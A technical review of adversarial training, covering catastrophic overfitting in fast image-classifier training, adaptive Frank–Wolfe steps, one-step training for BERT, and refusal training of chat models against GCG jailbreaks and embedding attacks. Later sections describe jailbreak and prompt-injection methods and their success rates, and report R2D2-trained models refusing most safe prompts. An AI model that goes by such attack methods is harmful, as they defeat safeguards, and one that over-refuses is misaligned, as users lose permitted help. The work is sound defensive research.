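Both kinds of alignment give only a short warning. In the run that Teymourian and colleagues examined, PertAlign and gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. Pan tracked a related measure, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, and it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. An epoch in that experiment has about 380 batches, and none of the statistics Pan checked once per epoch gave a consistent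 warning. A distortion check at the start of each epoch could therefore also miss the decline.

### Preventing the collapse

Gradient alignment can also be part of the training objective. The regulariser GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty to the loss:

λ · (1 − cos(gradient at x, gradient at x + η))

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse even at a bound of 32/255. Random starting points also helped at the usual bound of 8/255, but training with them collapsed at 10/255. Two-step PGD and the free method of Shafahi and colleagues also collapsed, though at larger bounds than plain FGSM, so a second attack step does not always prevent collapse.

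Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps mainly because it shortens the perturbation. With the recommended settings, the average distortion is at most 0.89, equivalent to an FGSM step of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. They tested this by training with the shorter step and no randomness, stopping each run before any collapse. Accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full FGSM step. A short perturbation helps here because the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. In a Frank–Wolfe attack, by contrast, low distortion results from sign changes caused by curvature.

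GradAlign's main drawback is its training time. Its penalty contains a gradient, so updating the weights requires differentiating through a gradient computation. This made training take about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also found that models trained with GradAlign remained less robust than those trained on multi-step attacks, and concluded that avoiding the collapse does not close the whole gap.

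More recent methods achieve similar robustness faster. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods on the same network with the same settings. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign reached 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack after 5,612 seconds of training. N-FGSM, a one-step method that starts from larger random noise and does not clip the perturbation to the bound, reached 47.77% in 1,941 seconds. Multi-step PGD with weight averaging reached 50.49% in 7,027 seconds. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset, GradAlign was the slowest method and less robust than N-FGSM.

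Pan's remedy leaves the attack unchanged but resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best value. The one-step method Pan used collapsed in two of four runs without the reset and in none of four with it. With the reset, its average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, almost the same as for multi-step PGD. The reset doesn't work with plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights lose their robustness too.

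## Adaptive Frank–Wolfe training measured on image classifiers

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts built a training algorithm, FW-AT-Adapt, on their distortion measure. It takes few attack steps while the gradient's signs stay stable during an attack, and more when they don't. On CIFAR-10 it was almost as robust as ten-step PGD training and took a third of the time. But training with two PGD steps throughout was slightly faster than FW-AT-Adapt and only one percentage point less robust.

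### How the number of steps changes

In each epoch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Attack the first few batches with two Frank–Wolfe steps, and train on the attacked images as usual.
2. Average the distortion of these attacks.
3. If the average is above a threshold r, halve the number of steps K. If it is below r, add two.
4. Use the new K for the rest of the epoch, and start from it when adjusting K in the next one.

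The measurement takes almost no extra time because the two-step attacks are also part of the training. K cannot exceed 15. A single high measurement cuts K from 12 to 6, for example, and returning to 12 takes three epochs of low measurements. If high and low measurements alternate, K settles into a small cycle, such as two steps in one epoch and four in the next.

The developer sets the threshold by choosing what share p of sign changes to accept between the two steps and applying the formula for two-step distortion, r = √(1 − 8p/9). A share of 24% gives r = 0.887, a threshold that Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used in one of their experiments. The shares they had measured in collapsed and robust models suggest a threshold between about 0.86 and 0.95, but the formula doesn't show which value is best.

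### The main experiment

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and limited the perturbation of each coordinate to 8/255 or 16/255. They started with networks already trained in the standard way and ran 30 epochs of adversarial training. They tested the trained networks with 50-step PGD and the stronger AutoAttack suite.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts compared the adaptive method with PGD and several faster methods, including FGSM with a random starting point, FGSM-Adapt, GradAlign, and the free method of Shafahi and colleagues. FGSM-Adapt checks several points between the original image and the FGSM attack and may choose a shorter step. In the example settings published with the adaptive method's code, FGSM-Adapt checks four points and the free method trains on each batch eight times in a row.

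The table gives four of the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 45.38% | 49.8 |
| PGD, two steps | 44.12% | 15.3 |
| FW-AT-Adapt | 45.09% | 16.9 |
| FGSM with a random start | 35.97% | 11.1 |

The adaptive method's accuracy was 0.29 points below that of ten-step PGD. This difference is too small to mean much, because each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point even when measured on all 10,000 test images. The one-point advantage over two-step PGD is more likely to be real, but it is still small.

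The times also allow an estimate of how many steps the adaptive method took. For T steps, the two PGD results fit a straight line:

training time in minutes ≈ 6.7 + 4.3 · T

The line predicts 11.0 minutes for one step, close to the 11.1 measured for FGSM. On the same line, 16.9 minutes corresponds to an average of about 2.4 steps.

The adaptive method took 52% longer to train than FGSM with a random start. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts describe its training time as on par with one-step methods, but this is true only of slower ones such as GradAlign.

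At 16/255, with a threshold of 0.887, adaptive training took 22.4 minutes. If each step took as long as it did at the smaller bound, training averaged about 3.6 steps. The trained model correctly classified 58.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 29.6% under 50-step PGD. Two fixed steps are a weaker substitute for the adaptive method at this bound, because the signs change more and a second step doesn't always prevent catastrophic overfitting.

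Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also tried two smaller datasets with larger images, each with about 10,000 training examples. On ISIC-2018, a set of photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, the adaptive method gave a better tradeoff between time and robustness than nearly all the alternatives. The advantage was much smaller on ImageWoof, a set of ten dog breeds. They tested these models only with 50-step PGD, which usually gives higher accuracies than AutoAttack.

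### Frank–Wolfe and PGD with equal steps

The Frank–Wolfe method itself did not make training faster. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained CIFAR-10 models for 40 epochs with one, two, three, five, seven or ten steps of either Frank–Wolfe or PGD, and averaged three runs of each. With the same number of steps, the two methods took similar times, as expected under a per-coordinate bound, and produced models with similar accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack.

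Another set of experiments covers several kinds of network, each trained for 61 epochs with ten attack steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives their accuracy under 20-step PGD. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Images | Network | Trained with PGD | Trained with Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 47.75% | 47.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 48.46% | 49.27% |
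| CIFAR-10 | Inception-V3 | 47.50% | 47.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 49.29% | 48.90% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 54.46% | 57.36% |

On CIFAR-10, the average difference between the two methods was 0.1 points. Frank–Wolfe did better on SVHN, and its lead grew to 3.5 points under 100 steps of PGD. Under a Euclidean bound, however, the two methods tied on SVHN too, at 70.0%.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts checked for misleading gradients by attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with Square, which uses only the model's output scores. Square was stronger than 100-step PGD on 48 images for the Frank–Wolfe-trained model and on 65 for the PGD-trained model. Misleading gradients therefore don't explain why Frank–Wolfe training kept up with PGD training.

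The constant c in the step-size rule made little difference. Values from 2 to 6 gave accuracies between 47.8% and 48.3% on CIFAR-10.

### Where the saving comes from

Since the two methods match when they take the same number of steps, FW-AT-Adapt saves time by taking fewer. Most of that saving does not require an adaptive rule. At 8/255, reducing PGD from ten steps to two shortened training by 34.5 minutes and lowered robust accuracy by 1.26 points. The adaptive method took 1.6 minutes longer than two-step PGD and recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy.

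It isn't clear that measuring distortion is what recovered it. When Tsiligkaridis and Roberts varied the threshold, the best values led to few steps early in training and modestly more later. A fixed schedule could do the same without a threshold to tune. For example, two steps for 18 epochs and three for the remaining 12 also average 2.4. Training one model each way would show how much the measurement contributes. Measuring distortion may be more useful for a new dataset or a larger bound, where the developer doesn't know in advance how many steps are enough.

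The rule needs Frank–Wolfe only for the first few batches of an epoch, where two steps measure distortion. A program could then use PGD with the chosen number of steps for the rest of the epoch. The result should be about the same, because the two attacks train equally robust models at equal steps.

### Tuning the threshold

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained five models at each of several thresholds. Higher thresholds led to more steps, longer training and more robust models. The best compromise was around 0.90 at 8/255 and 0.88 at 16/255, which correspond to sign changes of 21% and 25%.

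With a very high threshold, K rose steadily towards its limit of 15. If distortion never exceeds the threshold, K goes from 1 to 15 in seven epochs and stays there. Training for 30 epochs would then take about 65 minutes by the timing formula, longer than ten-step PGD. With a very low threshold, training used mostly one-step attacks.

The measured distortion tended to fall during training, smoothly with high thresholds and more erratically with low ones. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts inferred that strong attacks matter more later in training and are not needed in early epochs. They left explaining the decline to future work.

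Tuning the threshold also takes time. Three trial runs of the adaptive method take 51 minutes, slightly longer than one run of ten-step PGD. Searching for a good threshold could therefore cancel out all the time saved, unless the same threshold works for many later runs.

### The one-step baseline

The adaptive method's nine-point lead over FGSM with a random start probably overstates its advantage. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports 42.95% accuracy under AutoAttack for the same one-step method, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It reports 45.97% for ten-step PGD, close to the 45.38% reported by Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, so the results differ widely only for the one-step method. With a baseline of 43%, the adaptive method's lead would be about two points.

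However, one-step training is erratic, and both results may be typical. In the 2022 experiments, the random-start method fell to 0.00% on a larger network at 8/255, and on both networks at 12/255. Training length also matters. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 collapsed at epoch 91, long after a 30-epoch run would have ended. After the collapse, the attack turned most of the model's wrong answers into correct ones, so the attacked images were no longer hard examples to learn from.

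One-step training did much better on ImageNet, where the usual bounds are smaller. *Fast is better than free* reports 43.4% accuracy under PGD with ten restarts at 2/255 after 12 hours of training, compared with 43.3% after 52 hours for the free method. At 4/255, the one-step model reached 30.2% and the free model 31.1%, with the same difference in training time.

Another approach, ATAS (2022), adjusts the length of the attack step instead of the number of steps. On a ResNet-18, ATAS reached 30.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 12/255 after 0.29 hours of training, while GradAlign reached 28.6% after 0.57 hours.

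### Starting from a robust network

One step may be enough if the network is already robust when training begins. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned a Swin transformer (a large image model) already adversarially trained on other images. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, by contrast, started from networks with only ordinary training.

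On Caltech256, an image dataset with 256 categories, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network took 2.3 hours, and adversarial fine-tuning with seven-step PGD took 13.5. Updating only the last layer cut ordinary fine-tuning to 0.7 hours but adversarial fine-tuning only to 12.0, because computing the attacks still required passes through the whole network.

FGSM training took a quarter as long as PGD training. Averaged over several datasets, its robust accuracy was 0.39 points lower than PGD's at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, and it never collapsed at those bounds. Random starts and GradAlign did not improve robustness, and GradAlign made training 51% longer. Since FGSM's one step was nearly as effective as PGD's seven, adapting the number of steps can improve very little at these bounds.

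On Caltech256, Zhao and Bagchi report the highest test accuracy reached during training, which would hide a late collapse. They measure it under ten-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. At 16/255, FGSM collapsed when they updated the whole network, but it remained stable even at 32/255 when they updated only the last layer. The original robust training also takes compute, although many later tasks can share it.

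### Fast methods in 2026

The best current one-step methods nearly match multi-step training. Pan and Yao trained every method in their benchmark for 100 epochs and repeated each experiment three times. They used a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack, followed by training time in seconds.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
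|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5%, 7,027 | 26.9%, 7,015 | 19.8%, 28,573 |
| LIET | 50.0%, 2,605 | 26.6%, 2,344 | 19.9%, 11,463 |
| NuAT | 50.1%, 2,937 | 14.4%, 3,092 | 10.2%, 15,309 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6%, 1,824 | 26.2%, 1,878 | 18.7%, 10,000 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8%, 1,941 | 24.9%, 2,063 | 18.8%, 8,163 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1%, 1,902 | 21.4%, 2,066 | 16.3%, 8,129 |

LIET, which removes label information during training to prevent collapse, was within half a point of PGD on all three datasets and took about 33% to 40% as long. Pan and Yao developed LIET themselves, with two colleagues, so an independent test would be useful. FGSM-RS-CS, which is designed to converge more smoothly, was the fastest method on CIFAR-10 and only two points behind PGD.

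Other fast methods were less dependable. NuAT, which penalises inconsistent predictions, was second only to PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 but did worst on the two harder datasets. The random-start method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over the three runs. FGSM-PGI, which builds each attack from earlier gradient information, used 18.6 gigabytes of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, four times as much as LIET. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes fast training as susceptible to collapse, and compares a collapsed model to one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its answers.

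Changes outside the inner loop can matter more than the number of attack steps. In the same benchmark, adding weight averaging to PGD raised its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5% and lengthened training by only 1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by three points. The gain under attack is almost five times the difference between two and ten PGD steps in the experiment of Tsiligkaridis and Roberts.

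Pan and Yao did not include FW-AT-Adapt, so we don't know how it compares with these methods. In the original experiment, it took 1.5 times as long as FGSM with a random start. At that ratio, it would take about 2,900 seconds on CIFAR-10 in this benchmark. LIET took 2,605 seconds, so FW-AT-Adapt would have to exceed 50% accuracy under AutoAttack to justify the extra time.

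## One attack step or several: an experiment on BERT

On CIFAR-10, training with two attack steps gave almost as much robustness as training with ten. For text classifiers, Yang and colleagues used a single step in a method called Fast Adversarial Training (FAT). It made BERT far more robust than five-step PGD training did with the same number of backward passes. But the two methods differed in more than the number of steps, so the experiment doesn't show that one step works as well as five.

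### Comparing the signs of perturbations

FAT is based on two measurements. For the first, Yang and colleagues took 1,000 IMDB test reviews and perturbed each review's embeddings twice, once with a single gradient step and once with several. The two perturbations had the same sign in more than 90% of coordinates. This held for both an ordinary BERT and one trained on PGD attacks, with closer agreement in the latter. They concluded that the extra steps were redundant.

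Some of this agreement is automatic, because if both attacks start at the same point, the first step of the longer attack has the same direction as the single step. Suppose the longer attack has five equal steps and the last four are unrelated to the first. If the gradient's components follow a bell curve, the signs will still agree in about 65% of coordinates. The measured 90% is well above that, so the later gradients pointed in similar directions.

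The second measurement compared the perturbations that one-step attacks produced for the same text in successive training epochs. Their signs agreed in 77% to 97% of coordinates, so one epoch's perturbation is a reasonable guess at the next epoch's.

### How FAT computes its attack

The PGD training that FAT is meant to replace starts from small random noise and adds several steps of length α along the gradient, without projection. FAT takes one longer step from a different starting point:

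start: δ₀ = u · sign(δ_old) / √(n·d)

attack: δ = δ₀ + ε · g / ‖g‖

Here δ_old is the perturbation of the same text from the previous epoch, n the number of words and d the number of coordinates in each embedding. For each coordinate, u is a random number between 0 and ε₀. The gradient g comes from a forward and a backward pass at δ₀. In the first epoch there is no old perturbation, so the signs are random.

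For a made-up text with four coordinates, √(n·d) is 2. If the old signs are (+, −, +, +) and the random numbers are 0.02, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.05, the starting perturbation is (0.010, −0.020, 0.005, 0.025). Suppose the gradient there is (1, −2, 2, 0), which has length 3. With ε = 0.2, the step is (0.067, −0.133, 0.133, 0) and the final perturbation is (0.077, −0.153, 0.138, 0.025). The last coordinate keeps its old sign only because the new gradient is zero there.

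Yang and colleagues set ε₀ to 0.05 and ε to 0.2. The starting point then has a typical length of 0.05/√3, or about 0.03, so the new gradient determines most of the perturbation. A step of 0.2 spread evenly over the 268 words of an average IMDB review moves each embedding by only about 0.012.

A variant, FAT-I, computes new perturbations only every I epochs and reuses the stored ones in between. Each group of I epochs takes I + 1 backward passes per text, compared with 2I for FAT. That is three-quarters as many passes when I = 2 and two-thirds as many when I = 3.

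For IMDB, FAT stores only the old signs, which take about 0.6 gigabytes at one bit per coordinate, while FAT-I stores the full perturbations, which take about 20 gigabytes at the usual four bytes per number.

### Results on three datasets

Yang and colleagues trained BERT-base on IMDB, AG News and QNLI, a task in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They compared FAT trained for 30 epochs with five-step PGD trained for 10. Both use 60 backward passes per training text, since FAT uses two per epoch and PGD uses six.

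The baseline results come from *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), which also reports training times. On IMDB, an epoch took 1,059 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning and 5,664 seconds with PGD, so each attack step added about 920 seconds. By this estimate, 30 epochs of FAT would take 16.5 hours on the same graphics card and 10 epochs of PGD would take 15.7 hours, so their training times would also be nearly equal.

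The table shows accuracy in percent, with the attacks run on 800 test texts per dataset. Flooding-X, a defence that uses no attacks, reverses the weight update whenever the training loss falls below a chosen level. This stops the model from fitting its training data too closely.

| Training | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | QNLI, TextFooler | QNLI, BERT-Attack |
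|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 24.5 | 20.3 | 20.5 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| PGD, five steps | 95.0 | 26.3 | 21.3 | 37.2 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 24.0 |
| Flooding-X | 97.5 | 40.5 | 32.3 | 42.4 | 27.4 | 27.9 | 26.2 |
| FAT, random start | 94.9 | 67.3 | 49.8 | 60.8 | 48.6 | 44.8 | 28.1 |
| FAT | 95.0 | 70.8 | 55.1 | 62.3 | 48.0 | 48.3 | 33.0 |

Under the TextFooler attack, FAT beat PGD by 44.5 points on IMDB, 25.1 on AG News and 20.2 on QNLI. On unaltered text, FAT was at least as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning.

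The starting point explains little of this lead. Yang and colleagues call it crucial, but FAT with a random start scored 67.3% on IMDB, and using the old signs added only 3.5 points. The old signs helped in all six tests on IMDB and QNLI, including those with TextBugger, which changes both characters and words. On AG News, they raised accuracy under TextFooler but slightly lowered it under the other two attacks. Each score comes from 800 texts and has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the consistent gains on IMDB and QNLI are better evidence than any single difference.

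Reusing perturbations usually reduced robustness only slightly. Under TextFooler, updating them every second epoch changed accuracy from 70.8% to 68.8% on IMDB, from 62.3% to 60.4% on AG News and from 48.3% to 48.4% on QNLI. Updating them every third epoch lowered IMDB accuracy to 64.0% under TextFooler and 43.1% under BERT-Attack. Perturbations computed for an earlier version of the model can still be useful for training, which suggests that finding the strongest attack each time is not essential.

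### The white-box test

TextFooler uses only the model's output scores, so a model can resist it without being robust to an attacker who knows the weights. Yang and colleagues therefore also used GBDA, which uses the model's gradients to optimise a table of word probabilities and then draws altered texts from that table.

| Training | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4% | 0.4% | 16.3% |
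| Flooding-X | 40.0% | 16.3% | 47.8% |
| FAT | 46.8% | 26.5% | 42.3% |

FAT kept much of its accuracy under GBDA, which broke ordinary BERT almost completely on two of the datasets. But GBDA relies on the model's gradients, so it could also fail because training had made those gradients uninformative. FAT's lead over Flooding-X was 30 points on IMDB and 20 on AG News under TextFooler. Under GBDA it was only 7 and 10, and Flooding-X did better on QNLI. Part of FAT's lead under TextFooler may therefore depend on how that attack searches. There are no GBDA results for the PGD-trained model, so the comparison between one step and five relies on the other attacks.

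### What else differed between FAT and PGD

Yang and colleagues argue that FAT beats PGD because the extra steps in PGD change the perturbation very little, and skipping them leaves time for more epochs. The extra epochs plausibly helped, because FAT's robustness rose quickly at first and, on AG News and QNLI, was still rising slowly after 30 epochs. But the PGD and ordinary fine-tuning results they copied came from 10-epoch runs. Without 30-epoch runs of PGD and ordinary fine-tuning, we can't tell how much of the lead came from longer training alone.

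The size of the perturbation may also have differed. Liu and colleagues give the number of PGD steps but not their size, saying only that most settings followed earlier work. Size can matter a great deal, since accuracy under TextFooler doubled when Li and colleagues raised the PGD bound on AG News from 0.01 to 0.1. FAT's step of 0.2 is larger than either bound. If the copied PGD runs used perturbations near the small end of this range, much of FAT's lead could come from its larger perturbations.

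PGD's benefit also varies between research groups. On IMDB, Li and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under TextFooler by 15.7 points, while Liu and colleagues found a gain of only 1.8. On AG News, Li's group found the smaller gain, 5.7 points against 16.7. The two groups set different attack limits, but the variation still makes a PGD result copied from a single paper a weak baseline.

FAT's results are good evidence for combining one fairly large attack step, many epochs and reused directions, but they don't show what would happen if a developer added four attack steps and kept everything else the same.

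### Other tests of the number of steps

The closest controlled comparison in text used a chat model, Gemma 2B. Xhonneux and colleagues trained it to refuse harmful requests while an attack perturbed its embeddings. The attack took either ten steps or a single step the size of the whole perturbation bound, and they kept the other settings the same. They tested the models with GCG, a gradient-guided search for a string of tokens that makes a model comply. GCG's success rate fell from 70% before training to 17.5% after ten-step training and 7.5% after one-step training.

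The test used only 40 requests, so these rates correspond to seven and three successes, too few to show that one step was better. One-step training also lowered scores on general-knowledge and science questions slightly more than ten-step training did. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the loss was 2.5 points with one step and 1.4 with ten. Still, one step was enough for most of the gain, whereas training without any attack lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points.

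*SecPO* (2026) reports contrary evidence from experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the material a model processes. The attack adjusted ten embeddings inserted into the input, taking either five or ten steps. Ten steps gave lower attack success rates than five at all three insertion points.

But the learning rate was the same in both cases, so a ten-step attack could move the embeddings about twice as far. Li and colleagues found that robustness peaked at ten steps for PGD, but they also kept the length of each step fixed, so more steps meant larger perturbations. Neither experiment separates the effect of aiming the perturbation better from the effect of making it larger.

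The number of steps can also change a model in ways that ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, compared one-step and twenty-step training on four datasets. Accuracy on normal text never differed by more than 0.7 points. Shuffling the words, however, lowered accuracy in classifying sentences as subjective or objective to 77.7% for the one-step model and 72.6% for the twenty-step model. The twenty-step model evidently relied more on word order. The researchers didn't attack the models with altered text, so it is unclear whether this difference affects robustness.

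### Applying distortion to BERT

The Frank–Wolfe analysis can be used to judge the extra steps without training a second model. If 10% of the gradient's signs change between two steps, the distortion is about 0.95 with c = 2. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found values in this range for their more robust image classifiers and argue that further steps add little at that level of distortion. FAT's sign agreement of over 90% looks like the same result for text.

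However, the two percentages measure different things. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts compare the gradient's signs at successive steps, while Yang and colleagues compare whole perturbations. A gradient can change sign without changing the sign of the total perturbation. If the first step moves a coordinate up by 0.05 and the second moves it back by 0.03, the total is still positive, so Yang and colleagues don't count the change.

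Suppose the second step is larger than the first in half of the places where the sign changes. The totals would then show only half of the changes. A disagreement of 10% after two steps would mean that 20% of the gradient's signs had changed, which gives a distortion of 0.91. That is very close to 0.90, the threshold that worked best for adaptive training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the rule could easily have led to either more steps or fewer.

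FAT's Euclidean steps could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. They move each coordinate in proportion to its slope, so coordinates with almost no slope barely affect the perturbation, but a comparison of signs counts every coordinate equally. If most of the disagreements are in such coordinates, the perturbations are more alike than the percentage suggests. The cosine between successive gradients would account for this.

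The high agreement may also be specific to small perturbations, because a gradient can change more over a longer distance. Xhonneux and colleagues allowed each token's embedding to move by a tenth of the average embedding's length, and FAT's measurement may not hold for attacks that large.

### An experiment to close the gap

Measuring distortion directly would take very little computation. For each of 1,000 IMDB reviews, a program would compute the gradient at the original embeddings, take one full Frank–Wolfe step of length ε, and compute the gradient again. With β as the angle between the two gradients, the two-step distortion for a Euclidean bound and c = 2 is:

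distortion = √(1 − (4/9)(1 − cos β))

This takes two forward and two backward passes per review. Repeating it at several perturbation sizes and after each training epoch would show when the gradient's direction begins to change substantially.

The next part would test whether distortion predicts the benefit of more steps. A researcher would train BERT with one, two and five attack steps, keeping the starting points, number of epochs and total step length the same. For example, one run could take one step of 0.2 and another five steps of 0.04. Ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of epochs would show the effect of longer training. If distortion is a useful measure for text, five steps should add little robustness over one when distortion is close to 1, and more when it is lower.

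At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured, three runs of 30 epochs for each of the three attack lengths would take about eleven days on a single graphics card, for one dataset and one perturbation size. Testing the prediction properly would need at least one larger perturbation size, where distortion is likely to be lower.

### Catastrophic overfitting in text models

Image classifiers trained on one-step attacks can suddenly collapse, a failure called catastrophic overfitting, but no one appears to have published a report of this in a text model. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few researchers have trained text models on one-step attacks and then run a strong multi-step attack on their embeddings. Yang and colleagues tested FAT only with attacks that produce real text.

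Their results don't look like a collapse. The IMDB model kept 46.8% accuracy under GBDA, which takes many gradient steps, whereas collapsed image classifiers often fall to nearly zero under multi-step attacks. Larger steps did not cause a sudden failure either. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, training with a single step of length 14/255 was enough to make an image network collapse. When Yang and colleagues raised ε as high as 1.0, five times their usual setting, accuracy under TextFooler fell considerably but stayed above that of every other defence they compared.

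On IMDB, robustness declined slightly after 30 epochs, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting as the perturbations became too similar. This slow decline differs from a collapse within one epoch, but ruling out a larger loss of robustness in the embedding space would require an attack on the embeddings.

Pre-training might protect BERT from collapse. The pre-trained image network that Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned with FGSM did not collapse until the bound reached 16/255. But that network had already learned to resist attacks during pre-training, and BERT's standard pre-training includes no attacks.

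A developer could watch for signs of the collapse with almost no extra computation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an early sign in image models. Before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. FAT already computes the loss at the starting point and at the attacked point, so the developer would only have to count how often the second is lower. A ten-step PGD attack on the embeddings of 1,000 held-out reviews would be a more direct check. It would take 10,000 backward passes, a fifth as many as one epoch of FAT training on IMDB.

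## Token search or embedding perturbation: training chat models to refuse

Unlike a classifier, which chooses among a few labels, a chat model writes its own reply. Developers want it to refuse some requests and help with the rest. A jailbreak is an attack meant to get a harmful reply to a request that the model would normally refuse. The first adversarial training method that worked well for this task searched for attacks made of real tokens. Later methods perturb the embeddings or hidden layers instead, which takes far fewer passes through the model.

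### The refusal-training loss

The inner loop now has a specific target. Each training example contains a harmful request x, a harmful reply that the attack tries to produce, and a refusal. The attack looks for the allowed perturbation δ that makes the harmful reply most likely. Training then minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = −log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

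The "toward" part of the loss raises the probability of the refusal under attack, and the "away" part lowers the probability of the harmful reply. The "utility" part trains the model on ordinary conversations with no attack. Without it, a model could minimise the loss by refusing everything.

R2D2, the first of the methods below, uses −log(1 − p) for the away part, where p is the probability of the harmful reply. CAT, a later method, uses log p. Both losses fall as p falls, but their gradients differ. With respect to the log-odds of the harmful reply, log(p/(1 − p)), the gradient is p for R2D2's loss and 1 − p for CAT's. When p is 0.01, R2D2's gradient is at 1% of its maximum and CAT's is at 99%. CAT's loss also has no lower limit, since log p keeps falling as p approaches 0.

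Xhonneux and colleagues, who developed CAT, found that the away part tended to dominate training and that the affected models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set a cutoff, usually −5, beyond which this part has almost no effect. They also tried R2D2's version with their own attack, but couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful.

### R2D2: searching for tokens during training

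*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) and a set of 510 harmful behaviours for testing chat models. R2D2 trains a model against GCG, the gradient-guided token search. Each GCG step uses the gradient to propose token replacements, much as HotFlip does, then runs the model on several hundred candidates and keeps the best. Finding one attack from scratch took 20 minutes on one A100 graphics card for a model with seven billion weights.

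To make training practical, Mazeika and colleagues borrowed an idea from the free method of Shafahi and colleagues and reused earlier attacks. R2D2 does the following:

1. Draw eight attacked requests from a permanent pool of 180.
2. Improve each attack with five search steps against the current model.
3. Update the model with the three-part loss.
4. After every 50 updates, restart 20% of the attacks so that the pool stays varied.

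On average, R2D2 improves each attack once every 22 or 23 updates. The full run of 500 updates included 4,000 of these improvements. Building 4,000 attacks from scratch would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, while all of R2D2's training took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight A100s).

GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, built on Mistral 7B, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without R2D2. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

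### Refusing everything as a way to be robust

A low attack success rate can also mean that a model refuses almost everything. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) reran R2D2 on Mistral 7B and tested the model at several points during training. They first used a fixed set of GCG attacks made for one earlier version, then computed new attacks for each version. They also measured how often the model refused safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and asked three people to rate its answers to 60 harmless prompts.

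| Model updates | Success of fixed attacks | Success of new attacks | Safe prompts refused | Clearly helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25% |

The model was never both robust and useful at any point in this table. The later versions also looked much safer against the fixed attacks than they were. After 500 updates of ordinary fine-tuning, 57.8% of the fixed attacks succeeded, and the model refused 7.6% of safe prompts.

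Lan and colleagues also found signs that the same internal features control both behaviours. After 500 updates, removing three directions from one layer's activations lowered the success of the fixed attacks from 25.0% to zero, but raised refusals of safe prompts from 22.8% to 96.8%.

Their final success rate for new attacks is ten times the 5.9% that Mazeika and colleagues reported. The experiment was a single run with low-rank fine-tuning, so it may not match the original model. It still shows that R2D2's result can depend heavily on when training stops.

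### CAT and CAPO: perturbing the embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) keeps the three-part loss but replaces the token search with ten gradient steps on the prompt's embeddings. The paper's main text gives the bound on each token's perturbation as 0.05 to 0.1 of the average embedding length, depending on the model, but the appendix lists 0.3 for CAT on the two smallest models. Seven in eight training examples are ordinary conversations.

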